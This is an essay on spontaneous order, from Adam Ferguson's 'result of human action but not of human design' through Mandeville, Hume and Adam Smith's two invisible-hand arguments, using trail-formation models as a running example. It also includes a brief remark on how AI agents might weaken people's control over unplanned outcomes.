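# Results of Human Action but Not of Human Design: Spontaneous Order from Ferguson to AI Agents

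## Outcomes that people cause but nobody plans

Spontaneous order is a stable social pattern that arises from many separate actions and that nobody planned as a whole. Languages, customs and market prices are the usual examples. The idea took shape in eighteenth-century Scotland, where the philosopher Adam Ferguson described institutions as the result of human action but not of human design, and Adam Smith argued that people pursuing private gain can benefit the public without meaning to. In the twentieth century the economist Friedrich Hayek based a theory of markets, law and liberty on it, and linguists, biologists and physicists have applied related ideas to grammar, ant colonies and crowds. Most of the dispute is about how much the idea explains and whether unplanned patterns deserve the trust many of its defenders place in them.

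### Natural, designed and spontaneous

Weather would exist without people, whereas a statute exists because legislators wrote and enacted it to bring about a particular result. English fits neither description, because it could not exist without speakers, yet nobody planned it. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, by the political theorist Norman Barry (1982), uses weather and statutes as examples of the natural and the designed, and adds a "third realm" of institutions and practices that people's actions produce without anybody's specific intention. Weather is now a slightly less clear example of the natural, because emissions from burning fuel alter the climate. The resulting warming is also something that people cause and nobody planned, though few would call it an order.

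Hayek thought that European philosophy had relied for too long on only two classes, the natural and the artificial. In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), he traced this division to the Sophists of the fifth century BC and argued that it entered European thought permanently when Aristotle adopted it. His earlier essay *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964, reprinted 1981) describes how, as a result, people once assumed that every useful institution, including money and writing, must have come from an inventor, a lawgiver or an agreement among wise men.

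A language can change without anyone planning it. In *A Note on Explaining Language Change*, the linguist Esa Itkonen cites the Latin verb forms *es* ("you are") and *est* ("he or she is"). In the speech from which the Romance languages descend, both forms became *es*, which left one word with two meanings. Spanish speakers resolved the ambiguity by borrowing a form for "you are" from the future tense, so Spanish now has *eres* for "you are" and *es* for "he or she is". Speakers wanted to be understood, and their efforts changed the grammar.

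An outcome can be designed even if nobody wanted it. A statute is often a compromise that pleases none of the legislators who voted for it. In *Spontaneous Order*, a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, the philosopher Elaine Sternberg (2025) counts a committee's result as coordinated because its members follow a constructed procedure that determines the official text. Her test for a spontaneous order is that no coordinator arranged the pattern. That test alone is too broad, since nobody arranges a snowflake either. Sternberg lists snowflakes among spontaneous orders and crystals among natural ones, although a snowflake is a crystal. For social patterns, the test should also require that the pattern consist of what people do. There must also be a pattern, since, as Sternberg observed in an earlier essay for Econlib, not all unintended consequences are orderly.

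### A path across a field

When bus passengers cross a wet field to reach a shop, each takes the shortest dry route, and after some weeks there is a path. Hayek also used footpaths as an example, in a passage that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Understanding Spontaneous Order* reprints. In his account, each walker at first looks for the route that seems best to him. A route that someone has already used is easier to use again, so clear tracks gradually appear and people give up the alternatives. Essential Scholars' *Spontaneous Order* (2023) describes a campus after a night of snow, where the second student steps where the first has flattened the snow.

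Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár, in *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*, turned this story into equations. They give every spot of ground a number *G* for how comfortable it is to walk on. Footsteps raise *G* and regrowth lowers it. For a single spot their equation amounts to

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{G_0 - G}{T} + I f\left(1 - \frac{G}{G_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *G*₀ is the untouched state of the ground, *T* is how long a trail lasts before the vegetation recovers, *I* is the mark one footstep leaves, *f* is the number of footsteps on the spot per unit of time, and *G*max is the clearest a trail can get. The last bracket shrinks towards zero as the trail nears that limit, because bare earth cannot become much barer. Each walker then heads in a direction that averages the direction of the destination and the direction of ground that is easier to walk on, with nearby ground counting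 for more.

In the simulations, people begin by walking straight to their destinations. Then they drift onto trails that others have made. Busy trails improve, little-used ones grow over, and routes to different destinations merge for part of their length. If a worn trail has only a small advantage over rough grass, the direct routes survive. If the advantage is very large, the trails form the shortest network that joins all the points. With realistic values, the network falls between these two. The wish for a short route does not fully explain this shape, and no walker planned it. The model also reproduces an unusual island of grass in the middle of a trail system on a Stuttgart campus. Comparing the simulated trails with photographs shows that these rules can produce such shapes, but not that real pedestrians follow them exactly.

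The feedback that drives this process also occurs in city crowds. *Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (Moussaid, Garnier and colleagues, 2010) illustrates it with an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran on the streets of New York. One person staring at a point led 40% of passers-by to look the same way; five people led 80%, and fifteen up to 90%. Each person who looks up makes the next more likely to do so. The feedback is limited because people lose interest and walk on, just as regrowth limits it on the field.

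All the walkers caused the path, but almost none of them individually made a difference to it. If untouched ground has *G*₀ = 0, the equation settles at *G*/*G*max = *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* = *ITf*/*G*max measures traffic against regrowth. When *x* is 4, the trail has 80% of its greatest possible clarity. If one walker in a hundred stays at home, *x* falls to 3.96 and the trail's clarity is still just under 80%. If half of them stay at home, it falls to 67%. The grass grows back completely only if everybody stops, with about 37% of the wear left after a time *T* and 5% after three times as long. These figures assume that the remaining walkers keep to their old route. In the full model, a fainter trail also attracts fewer people, so a big enough loss of traffic can cause further losses, and *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* reports trails only where regular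 use reinforces them. Most of the walkers would therefore have to stop for the path to vanish, but no particular walker would have to be among them.

Everyone who takes the shortcut means to save steps, and no one means to make a path, as the linguist Martti Nyman says in a passage Itkonen quotes. Sternberg calls this "the unintended coordination of intentional action". A few walkers may have hoped that a path would form, but it was still unplanned if they only walked and did nothing to arrange it.

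Walkers have less power to move a path than the groundskeepers, who may never cross the field. The first few walkers could have shifted it by starting a few yards to the left, but they didn't know they were choosing for anyone else. A later walker who dislikes the route can only wear a faint track of his own. Even groundskeepers do not always succeed. At Illinois State University, they reseed worn strips or block them with plants, but sometimes people keep walking there. Lloyd Watkins, the university's president from 1977 to 1988, once stood beside such a track and ordered concrete for that spot. 99% Invisible's *Least Resistance* likewise finds that signs and barriers have mixed results, and that people sometimes make new paths around the barriers.

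### Input and steering

The walkers supply human input, which here means the labour, knowledge, purchases and decisions that people feed into a process, whether or not anyone steers it. Their input is their footsteps and what each of them knows about puddles and bus times. Steering means choosing among possible outcomes for a whole society and being able to correct its course. The groundskeeper does something similar for a lawn by sowing seed. The walkers don't steer, because none of them compared possible paths and picked this one, and none who regrets it can move it.

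The walkers still have some control over the path. It exists only while they use it, and its course depends on where they want to go. If the shop closes and another opens at the far corner of the field, the old track will grow over and a new one will appear without anyone deciding that it should. People can therefore control an outcome that nobody steers, in the sense that it depends on what they do and changes when their aims change. This control is weaker than steering in two ways.

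Walkers can abolish the path only by acting together. They would have to agree to keep off the grass and hold one another to the agreement, and a crowd that can do that has begun to direct the outcome deliberately. An outcome can also depend on people without giving them what they want. Moussaid and colleagues count traffic jams, and the clogging of exits by fleeing people, among the products of the same kind of process. Drivers don't want a jam, and each could reduce it slightly by staying at home, yet it depends on them as fully as a path depends on its walkers.

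People who cannot direct an outcome can sometimes still control the conditions in which it forms. Hayek's example is a crystal. A chemist cannot build one by placing the molecules, but can create the conditions in which crystals will form, without controlling the size and position of each. Hayek held that we can likewise shape the general character of a social order but not its detail. The news site digg.com, which Moussaid and colleagues describe, worked in this way. Somebody chose an algorithm that gave more prominence to the stories many users marked as liked, but no editor chose the front page. Helbing and his co-authors propose a similar use for their model. A planner who knows where people enter a park and where they are going could use it to lay paths that walkers would accept.

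### Explaining an order and praising it

Much of this literature combines an explanation, that order can arise without a designer, with an evaluation, that such order is good, or at least better than what a designer would produce. Barry finds an "ethical payoff" implicit in all the writers of the tradition, an expectation that people will do well if they cultivate spontaneous processes and distrust the claims of unaided reason.

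Itkonen objects that, applied to language, the explanation tells us only that everybody did the same thing for the same reason, which every sane historical linguist already knew. This seems right about some cases. If a thousand people each drop the same consonant, explaining why each of them did so leaves little more to explain about why the language lost it. The objection is less persuasive about the field, where the walkers' aims explain the merged trails only once we add the feedback through the ground. The explanation is useful where the pattern differs from what one could infer from a typical participant's intentions.

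Explaining an outcome as unplanned does not settle whether it is good. Itkonen accepts the term "invisible hand" where people's aims conflict, and gives war as a prime example. Two countries fight and both end in ruin, which neither intended. He proposes renaming the invisible hand the "invisible paw". Hayek, though confident in spontaneous order, did not think it inherently good either. In a market society, most people prefer a larger income for a given effort, and that regularity is enough to produce some kind of order. But he wrote that it "certainly does not by itself insure" a beneficent one. For that, he thought, people must also follow rules of morals and law.

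Arguments that move from one claim to the other often rely on survival. Barry points out that writers in the tradition use "spontaneous order" both for patterns that form out of uncoerced actions and for institutions that have outlasted their rivals, which need different explanations. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (1997) makes a similar distinction between aggregative and evolutionary explanations, and argues that the conservative use of the idea against liberals and planners comes from confusing the two. The fact that a footpath arose without a planner is no evidence that it beat other routes. That would require a process that tried several routes and discarded the bad ones, and even then survival would prove only that the path was fit for whatever the process selected. Barry accepts that prices coordinate a market, but he sees no obvious equivalent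 for a legal system, which may survive and still be a dead end that people need deliberate reasoning to leave.

Sternberg's paper goes much further in the other direction. She concludes from the existence of spontaneous orders that government action is seldom necessary and often counterproductive. One of her arguments is that these orders show deliberate organisation is not the only source of order, so nobody can simply assume that regulation is needed. That is sound, but it only shifts the burden of proof and doesn't settle whether regulation is needed in any particular case. She also cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's evidence that communities can look after shared pastures and fisheries better than state regulators do. This evidence is useful for an evaluation because it compares results, but it is less clear that it favours *undesigned* order. If herders meet and agree the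 rules for a pasture, the outcome would count as designed under Sternberg's own committee test.

Any such comparison needs a standard from outside the explanation. Helbing and his co-authors conjecture that a trail system is the shortest one compatible with the detours people will accept, and they call this an optimal compromise. It is optimal for walkers, but a gardener who wanted a lawn would judge it differently. It is hard to say what the best possible result would be for a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* treats languages as well adapted to their speakers' needs but rejects the idea that one could be optimally efficient.

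### Other walkers

Ants form paths too. An ant that finds food lays a chemical trail on its way home, other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and trails that no longer lead to food evaporate. *Active Walker Model for the Formation of Human and Animal Trail Systems* describes human and animal trails with one set of equations. The same reasoning extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, selling or negotiating, with little human direction at each step. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal.

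If delivery robots directed by such agents replaced the people walking across the field, they would wear down the grass along their routes, and a path would form for the same reason as before. But people might lose their control over the path, because that control depended on their doing the walking. The path would reflect what people want only to the extent that the robots' destinations still came from people, and the grass would no longer grow back when people stayed home.

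## Ferguson and his predecessors on institutions without a founder, 1714 to 1767

Greek and Roman writers credited Sparta's laws to Lycurgus and Rome's senate to Romulus. Adam Ferguson argued in 1767 that such founders mostly got the credit for practices their peoples already had. Parts of this argument were older, and Barry finds one in Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge who defended the common law against the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hale thought that no single mind could take in the whole of a social order, since many minds had made it. He preferred a law that had served the kingdom for four or five hundred years to any new theory of his own. Bernard Mandeville and David Hume came closer to Ferguson's subject, because they asked how such an order begins.

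### Mandeville's hive

Mandeville was a Dutch physician who lived in London. His *Fable of the Bees* (1714), subtitled *Private Vices, Publick Benefits*, includes a poem he had published in 1705 about a rich hive full of cheats. Lawyers in the hive stir up quarrels for the fees, and vain bees keep many others at work supplying their luxuries. The bees grumble about the dishonesty until Jove makes every one of them honest. Then the lawyers have no cases, and the luxury trades close because nobody buys from them. The hive empties, and the few bees who remain move into a hollow tree.

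Mandeville argued that people spend and work largely out of vanity, greed and envy, and that their spending gives other people a living, so a nation that gave up these vices would become poor. The step from spending to public benefit is weaker than it looks, because although a thief makes work for a locksmith, in a town without thieves the locksmith could have made something that people wanted for its own sake. Mandeville also stretched the word "vice" to cover nearly anything a person does for his own gratification, including buying a good coat. Hume later objected that it is close to a contradiction to call something a vice and also say that it generally benefits society.

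Scholars disagree about whether Mandeville's hive is a spontaneous order. In an essay he added in 1723, Mandeville wrote that private vices may become public benefits through the "dextrous management of a skilful politician". The economist Jacob Viner, writing in 1953, took this literally and concluded that Mandeville wanted a government that actively managed trade. On that reading, the public benefit depends on someone directing the hive, so it is not a spontaneous order. Nathan Rosenberg answered in 1963 that the phrase stands for a framework of laws that took generations to build. Each reading has some support in Mandeville's text. In the 1714 volume, lawgivers deliberately tame selfish people by flattering them into self-restraint. In the second volume, of 1729, Mandeville says that we often credit to one man's genius what we owe to the experience of many generations, and he applies this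 to ships and to laws. Rosenberg's reading suits the second volume much better than the first.

### Hume's rowers

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume describes two men who row a boat together although neither has promised the other anything. Each pulls his oar because the other does. If one stops, the boat turns in a circle, and the other has no reason to go on. Hume calls this a convention, meaning a sense of common interest that people show one another and that leads them to follow a rule.

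He explains property in the same way. I leave you in possession of your goods because I expect you to leave me in possession of mine, and both of us have noticed what happens when people don't. The rule forms slowly and gains force as people repeatedly experience the trouble that breaking it causes. He adds that languages and money became established like this too. He could not have started from a promise or a social contract, because nobody could bind himself by giving his word before people had a convention of keeping it.

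The rowers illustrate only part of Hume's argument. They can see each other, and both want the boat to move, so they intend the result. In a large society, a single theft has no visible effect on the rule against stealing, and people are easily tempted by immediate gain. Hume thought this was why large societies need government. He also held that the system of property serves the public, although the people who began it had no such purpose. This is closer to spontaneous order than the rowers' cooperation is. Probably with Mandeville in mind, he accepted that politicians could strengthen people's feeling for justice by praising it, but denied that their praise could have created the feeling.

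Barry connects this with Hume's wider view that reason alone cannot work out in advance which moral and legal rules a society needs, and that people have to learn them from experience. He also warns that someone who gives up judging rules by reason may end up accepting whatever rules tradition hands down.

### Ferguson against the lawgivers

Ferguson discusses the origin of governments in the third part of *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), which his friend Hume disliked but which had many readers for about thirty years. He attacks the assumption, which Hayek would also criticise, that every orderly institution had an inventor. Readers found the names of founders in the old histories of Sparta and Rome, and attributed to an earlier design what people had in fact learned from experience.

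Ferguson gives several reasons for distrusting histories that credit a constitution to a single founder. Even nations that think a great deal about improvement cling to institutions whose faults they admit. The contemporaries of Romulus and Lycurgus knew less, and Ferguson infers that they would have been harder to persuade of a new constitution. He argues that having fewer settled institutions to give up would not have made them more willing to change, because simple societies notice the fewest defects in their way of life and so have the least wish to reform it. He adds that the institutions credited to these founders did not need a great man to contrive them, since simple nations commonly had a senate and an assembly of the people, and some had equality of property.

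Ferguson doubts that Romulus chose to create the senate. In the legend, Romulus killed his brother in order to reign alone, and such a man would hardly have wanted a senate to restrain him. Ferguson thinks Romulus more probably found around him a class of men who insisted on a share in his decisions and without whom he could do nothing. Rome then built up its constitution through temporary expedients, as its parties fought over their claims.

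Ferguson thinks the founders were probably leading men among people already inclined to the same institutions. In his view, nobody could have carried out a plan for such institutions without "the concurring humour and disposition of his age", which leaves room for lawgivers who had that support.

Ferguson also makes a much stronger claim, that "no constitution is formed by concert, no government is copied from a plan". Twenty years later, delegates in Philadelphia drafted a constitution for the United States, which the states then ratified. Ferguson could reasonably have replied that the delegates reworked institutions they knew from the colonies and Britain, and that the plan would have failed with an unwilling public, but this reply defends only the weaker claim.

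### How a government forms without a plan

Ferguson replaces the founder with many people who, in trying to remove an inconvenience or gain an advantage close at hand, "arrive at ends which even their imagination could not anticipate". The man who first said that he would take a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Nor did the man who first followed a leader see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, under which greedy men would one day seize his possessions.

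Ferguson thinks people make plenty of plans, but anyone who plans for others is opposed by every person who would rather plan for himself. The result of these conflicting plans may match none of them.

His history of European monarchy shows how this could work over centuries. The tribes that conquered Roman territory stayed organised as armies because they feared losing what they had taken. Each officer received land as temporary pay. Officers later turned these grants into grants for life, and then into ones their heirs could inherit. This created a hereditary nobility strong enough to defy kings and oppress everyone else. Kings who wanted to weaken the nobles protected the common people and encouraged their trades. In some countries this made the king a despot. Where the people had representatives in government, their new wealth gave them the means to restrain the king, so the same policy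 "turned against the crown". In Ferguson's account, limited monarchy came partly from kings trying to increase their own power.

Commentators disagree about whether this adds up to a theory. According to the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), the historian Ronald Hamowy traces the development of a theory of spontaneous order through Mandeville, Hume, Smith and Ferguson. The political theorist Craig Smith describes an approach to social explanation that the Scots shared, in which people want stable expectations and know little of the society around them, so they copy habits that seem to work, and conventions form without anyone deciding on them. AdamSmithWorks' *Human Action, But Not Human Design* (2021), a commentary for readers of the *Essay*, describes this part of it as "not precisely" spontaneous order but an account of how state institutions emerge, in which power matters most.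 The chapter's original title supports that reading. It was "The History of Subordination" in the Dublin edition of 1767 and became "The History of Political Establishments" only in later editions.

Ferguson does develop the idea. He says small states whose citizens can easily assemble tend to become republics, while large ones tend towards monarchy, and he lists the Dutch, the Swiss and the Swedes as exceptions. But he has nothing like a price system to explain why the separate actions fit together, and he never shows why the resulting institutions should be good. In the next chapter, he asserts that every community is obliged to take or keep the form best fitted to preserve its advantages. He gives no mechanism for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the last two parts of the book, about nations that ruined themselves. Craig Smith's word "approach" therefore seems to fit better than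 "theory".

### The famous sentence and its footnote

Ferguson sums up his account of origins by saying that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Hayek shortened this phrase for the title of his 1967 essay. Ferguson's wording is more exact because it allows for any number of designs, as long as the outcome did not come from carrying out any one of them.

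Ferguson does not say in this sentence that the outcome is good. Hayek borrowed the phrase for an idea that Eugene Heath's *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* (2014) describes as one about *beneficial* outcomes that nobody designed. Ferguson's own examples include good and bad outcomes. Property and law grow out of the first man's claim to a field, but the first follower of a leader ends up helping to create his own oppressors. Later in the chapter, Ferguson says that an unchecked prince, nobility or populace will bring about despotism, aristocratic abuse or anarchy, respectively, although hardly any party aims at these.

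The sentence has a footnote that reads only "De Retz's Memoirs". Cardinal de Retz was a French churchman and political intriguer whose memoirs appeared in 1717, almost forty years after his death. Heath finds the citation odd, since de Retz had learned from Machiavelli to believe that great men could influence history. He also notes that Ferguson's sentence, read strictly, does not rule out such influence.

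A simpler explanation may be that the note belongs to the next sentence, in which Ferguson quotes Oliver Cromwell as saying that a man never climbs higher than when he does not know where he is going. Ferguson says that this is even truer of communities, and that the most skilful politicians do not always know where they are leading the state. De Retz's memoirs include remarks by Cromwell on this theme, so Ferguson may have been citing the memoirs as his source. But he put the mark before Cromwell's name, which weakens this explanation.

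*For the Loss of a Footnote a Theory is Compromised* (2012), a post by Gavin Kennedy on his blog *Adam Smith's Lost Legacy*, draws much more from the note. Kennedy suggests that Ferguson reworked a religious idea he found in de Retz and Cromwell, that human plans fail because Providence has its own. He concludes that Ferguson did not originate the thought and never claimed to. Ferguson had been chaplain to the Black Watch, a Scottish regiment, and would have been comfortable with such an idea. But only Kennedy's guess about what Ferguson took from the memoirs connects the footnote to a doctrine of Providence.

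Ferguson's own opening chapter contains better evidence of his religion. He writes that we infer God's existence from physical powers working together to a good purpose, which he considers proofs of design, and that all we can do is collect the laws which "the author of nature" has established. The word "human" in "any *human* design" then looks deliberate, since it leaves room for a divine one. In her work on Ferguson's place in the history of ideas, Lisa Hill describes him as "classically and theologically inspired" but also sees clear anticipations of modern social science.

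Ferguson's explanation does not need the theology. Short-sighted people with conflicting plans would produce governments that no one foresaw whether or not God had arranged it, and Kennedy himself thinks the idea is more powerful without religion. Belief in Providence could matter more when judging whether the results are good, because someone who thinks God works through people's short-sighted actions has a reason to expect those actions to end well. But Ferguson did not rely on that expectation for political freedom.

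### Why undesigned institutions still need active people

Ferguson was content for the government to leave trade alone, as long as it protected traders and punished fraud. In *Of Population and Wealth*, another chapter of the *Essay*, he says that in any trade the experienced practitioner is the master and "every general reasoner is a novice". In his view, a merchant enriches his country by enriching himself, and harms it when he starts to make plans for it. Ferguson compares statesmen who take credit for a growing population to the fly in the fable, which thought it was turning the carriage wheel.

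Ferguson argues that free constitutions seldom or never come from a single person's scheme, but he adds that "the vigilance, activity, and zeal of single men" often preserve them. He names Cato and Brutus, who resisted the end of the Roman republic. Most defenders of a constitution need not be so noble, because the public interest is often safe, he says, because each person is determined to protect his own. He also thinks that free states get their wisest laws when opposing parties amend one another's proposals. Citizens have to insist on their rights, but they don't have to agree on a common plan or even care much about the public good.

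Nobody steers the balance between parties, but it demands more of people than a footpath does, which forms whatever the walkers are thinking about. The balance fails if people attend only to their private business, and Ferguson feared that commercial society would teach them to do so.

The danger comes from the division of labour, which he otherwise credits with making nations rich. In *Of Consequences that result from the Advancement of Civil and Commercial Arts*, the fourth part of the *Essay*, he explains that manufacturers keep dividing the work because a worker who attends to one small part of a job does it better and faster. Workers do many of the resulting tasks best without thought, since they make fewer mistakes when they move a hand or foot by habit than when they reflect. Factories therefore prosper where the workshop resembles "an engine, the parts of which are men". Adam Smith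 made a similar complaint nine years later. Ferguson extends his to the state, where officials who know nothing about public affairs as a whole can still do their jobs by following established forms. They too become like the parts of an engine, serving a purpose on which they have not agreed.

Ferguson finds this division of labour both impressive and worrying. He says no one could have foreseen the many occupations of a commercial country, and no one can fully comprehend them even now. He compares human establishments to those of the beaver, the ant and the bee, since all of them come from instinct responding to circumstances. But specialised work can diminish people in a way it does not diminish ants. In the workshop, the master's mind may improve while the workman's "lies waste", and in war the general gains knowledge that the soldier loses.

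Ferguson then asks what happens when people divide the work of citizenship too. Separating the clothier from the tanner gives us better cloth and shoes, but to separate the citizen from the statesman, and both from the soldier, is in his words "to dismember the human character". His main example is Rome. Marius, a general of the late republic, filled the legions with poor men who lived on their pay, and he and his successors turned these troops against the constitution. The power to defend the republic had passed from Romans who had an interest in it to others who had none. The Romans lost their own freedom to armies they had meant to use against the freedom of other nations.

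Good government can produce the same passivity. Ferguson fears that if the law protects people and their property without any effort on their part, they will retreat into business and pleasure and leave public affairs to whoever wants them. They may go on boasting of a free constitution while they neglect it. He denies that written law can protect them in that condition. Its influence comes from people who are determined to see its terms kept, not from "any magic power descending from shelves that are loaded with books". For the same reason, he thinks that a ruler cannot give his subjects liberty. If they hold it as a favour, the ruler can take it back, so each of them must be ready to claim it as a right.

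Ferguson partly saw a difficulty in his argument. His models of active citizenship were the ancient republics, where slaves did much of the work that left citizens free for politics and war. He calls the distinction between slave and citizen cruel and says that we feel its injustice. But he doubts that a labourer of his own time who has thought only of his own subsistence can help govern a nation, and he concludes that popular assemblies of such people are unfit to command. He is therefore least willing to trust the people most harmed by the division of labour with the active citizenship that might repair the harm. His historical evidence is also inconclusive. Rome had other troubles besides paid soldiers, and Ferguson thought modern Europe somewhat safer because a novice could quickly learn to use modern weapons.

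Ferguson's point about laws survives these objections. Unlike a path, which visibly grows over when people stop walking on it, a constitution can keep its offices, statutes and ceremonies long after citizens have stopped enforcing it. He says that such forms then "serve only to cover, not to restrain, the iniquities of power".

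## Adam Smith's two invisible hand arguments, 1759 and 1776

Ferguson explained how institutions could arise without a plan, but he gave no reason to expect good ones. Adam Smith gave reasons to expect good results, but in only two cases. He argued in 1759 that the extravagance of the rich feeds the poor, and in 1776 that merchants looking after their own capital raise their country's income. Both are invisible hand arguments, which claim that people pursuing private aims produce a public benefit they did not intend, and Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" in both.

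Readers have often merged Smith's two invisible hand arguments. Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL #39* treats "invisible hand" as Smith's term for the harmonious effects of people's dealings with one another, and uses it to reconcile the two books. But the landlords in the 1759 argument and the merchants in the 1776 argument produce their benefits in different ways, so a change that invalidated one argument could leave the other valid.

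### The landlord's stomach

The 1759 passage comes from a chapter of Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* about why people care so much for well-designed things. A man who finds the chairs in the middle of his room sets them against the wall, which is more trouble than sitting down on one. Another man sells a watch that loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for a better one, though he is no more punctual than before. Smith thinks ambition is often like this. A poor man's son imagines that a palace and servants would make him content, wears himself out to get them, and discovers in old age that they are "trinkets of frivolous utility". Smith calls this a deception but welcomes it, because it makes people farm, build and invent.

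He then describes a "proud and unfeeling landlord" who looks over his fields and, in imagination, eats the whole harvest himself. The argument that follows has five premises:

- The landlord can eat hardly more than the poorest peasant.
- He wants luxuries as well as food, such as fine cooking, a palace and servants.
- He needs other people's labour to get these luxuries, so he has to hire people.
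- The people he hires receive their food in return for their work.
- The land supports, at all times, nearly as many people as its produce can feed.

Smith concludes that the rich make "nearly the same distribution of the necessaries of life" as there would be if everyone owned an equal portion of the earth.

Suppose one man owns an estate that yields 1,000 sacks of grain a year. His household eats 20, twice as much as an ordinary one. The other 980 sacks feed 98 households of cooks, masons, gardeners and field workers, at 10 sacks each. If all 99 households divided the harvest equally, each would get about 10.1 sacks, only 1% more than the hired households eat.

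Smith's argument that the grain reaches other people depends on the owner needing their labour. The size of his stomach shows only that he cannot eat the 980 sacks himself. If 40 households could supply all the luxuries he wanted, he would have 580 sacks left and no reason to give them to anyone. If machines did all the work, he would have all 980 left. He might sell the surplus abroad for jewels, or feed it to more horses. If his stables took 300 sacks, the rest would feed 68 hired households instead of 98. Smith's premise about the land rules this out, but only by assuming that the food goes to people. It describes a country where landlords keep finding work for as many people as the harvest can support.

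The premises also do not determine how well anyone eats. If a household could survive on 5 sacks, the same 980 sacks could support 196 households, each with close to an equal share but half as well fed.

The equality also covers only necessities. With equal plots, a household would own its 10 sacks, but on the estate it gets them only as long as the owner wants its work. Smith goes well beyond his premises when he adds that people of all ranks are nearly level in ease of body and peace of mind, and that a beggar sunning himself beside the road has the security kings fight for. He was less cheerful in his Glasgow lectures. *History without providence* (Burgio, 2023) quotes him telling students that civilised countries sacrifice the time and labour of the poor to keep the rich in luxury.

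In *Adam Smith on Society's Exploitation of the Rich*, published in First Things, the political scientist James Rogers reads the whole passage as depending on self-deception, in which entrepreneurs work for their own happiness and mostly produce other people's. He isn't sure how seriously Smith meant it. The deception matters for growth because it explains why people bother to make the land yield 1,000 sacks, but distributing the sacks doesn't require it, since a landlord whose palace really did make him happy would hire the same masons.

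### The merchant's capital

The later passage, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, is part of an argument about trade policy. Britain banned or heavily taxed many imports that competed with its own products, including live cattle and woollen cloth. Smith argues that a country can employ only as many workers as its capital will maintain, so a ban on imports cannot add to its industry. It can only move capital into a different trade, and Smith asks whether the owners of capital would have chosen a better one by themselves.

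He gives two reasons to think so. One is that a merchant prefers to invest near home as long as the profits are about equal. He can keep an eye on his capital there, he knows whom to trust, and he understands the law if someone cheats him. Smith's example is an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon and brings back fruit and wine. None of these goods needs to pass through Amsterdam, yet the merchant pays for extra loading and some duties to bring part of them there, because he is uneasy when all his property is out of sight. Smith adds that capital employs more of a merchant's fellow citizens in home trade than in foreign trade.

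The other reason is that an employer's profit depends on the value of what his workers produce, so he looks for the industry whose product is worth most. Smith defines a society's annual revenue as the exchangeable value of everything it produces in a year, so when owners of capital keep it at home and make its product as valuable as they can, they also make the nation's revenue as large as they can. The merchant wants only security and gain, and an invisible hand leads him "to promote an end which was no part of his intention".

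Smith says only that a man pursuing his own interest "frequently" serves society better than when he intends to, and his argument has clear weak points. A merchant prefers to invest at home only while profits are nearly equal, so one who can earn much more in Lisbon will leave his capital there. He will still seek the most valuable product, but the jobs will be in Portugal.

Higher profit can also harm the public. Suppose a mill sells 100 yards of cloth at 10 shillings a yard, and each yard costs 6 shillings to make. It earns 400 shillings. Without rivals, it might cut production to 70 yards, raise the price to 13 shillings and earn 490, leaving its customers with less cloth at a higher price. Rivals prevent this by selling for less, so Smith's argument depends on competition, which he does not list among its steps. He knew that merchants disliked competition. In the same chapter he mentions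 a Dutch manufacturer at Abbeville who insisted that nobody set up similar works within thirty leagues, and he thinks that merchants and manufacturers combine more easily than farmers because they live close together in towns.

The 1759 argument would still work if a single landlord owned an entire country, because he could eat only so much and would feed the people who built and maintained his palace with the rest. It explains who eats a given harvest, while the 1776 argument explains why a country's total output is large but not who receives it.

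Smith then argues that a person in his "local situation" can judge where to employ his capital much better than any statesman can for him. He would not trust any council or senate with that decision, and he thinks it most dangerous in the hands of someone vain enough to think himself fit to make it. His example of interference is a ban on foreign wine to encourage winemaking in Scotland, where growers with hothouses could make good wine at about thirty times the cost of importing it. Smith thinks a law that used only a thirtieth more capital than importing would be absurd in the same way, though less obviously.

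### The coat and the chessboard

The first chapter of the *Wealth of Nations*, *Of the Division of Labor*, describes how thousands of separate trades fit together, which neither invisible hand passage explains. In it, Smith traces a day-labourer's coarse woollen coat back to the people who made it. A shepherd, a sorter, a comber, a dyer, a spinner and a weaver worked on it. Sailors brought the dyer's drugs from distant countries, and other people built the ships. Even the shepherd's shears required a miner, a brickmaker and a smith. Smith concludes that the poorest person in a civilised country depends on "many thousands" of others for what he has.

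The chapter also contains his better-known pin factory, where ten men who divide the work make 48,000 pins a day. By his estimate, a man working alone without training might not make one, and certainly could not make twenty. The pin factory is designed, because its master can see the whole process and arrange it, but nobody arranges the making of the coat. The shepherd need not know that the dyer exists, because each sells his product and buys what he needs. The University of Glasgow's *What would Adam Smith say about the problems we face today* (2026) takes the coat as evidence that prosperity is a collective achievement, which is fair if "collective" doesn't suggest a common plan.

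The labourer gets the coat because he has something to sell. Smith says that in a well-governed society everyone has a large quantity of his own work to exchange for other people's, which spreads plenty to the lowest ranks. Similarly, the hired households on the estate ate because someone wanted their work.

In the last edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1790), Smith added a passage about the "man of system" that his modern admirers quote nearly as often as the invisible hand. This man is so attached to his ideal plan of government that he cannot bear any departure from it, and he imagines he can arrange people as a hand arranges the pieces on a chessboard. But in society, Smith writes, "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". Things go well if people are inclined to move the way the legislator pushes them, and end in disorder if they aren't.

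Libertarianism.org reprints this passage as *The Man of System* and introduces it as being about spontaneous order and the planned economy. Knowledge Problem's *Adam Smith And The "Man Of System"* treats it as an argument about what planners cannot know. Both readings go somewhat further than the text. Smith is writing about party leaders who want to remodel the constitution in a time of unrest, and about sovereign princes, whom he calls by far the most dangerous of political speculators. His objection is that people have wills and interests of their own and will resist, which would be true even if the legislator knew everything about them. His argument about knowledge is in the *Wealth of Nations*, in the remark on the merchant's local situation.

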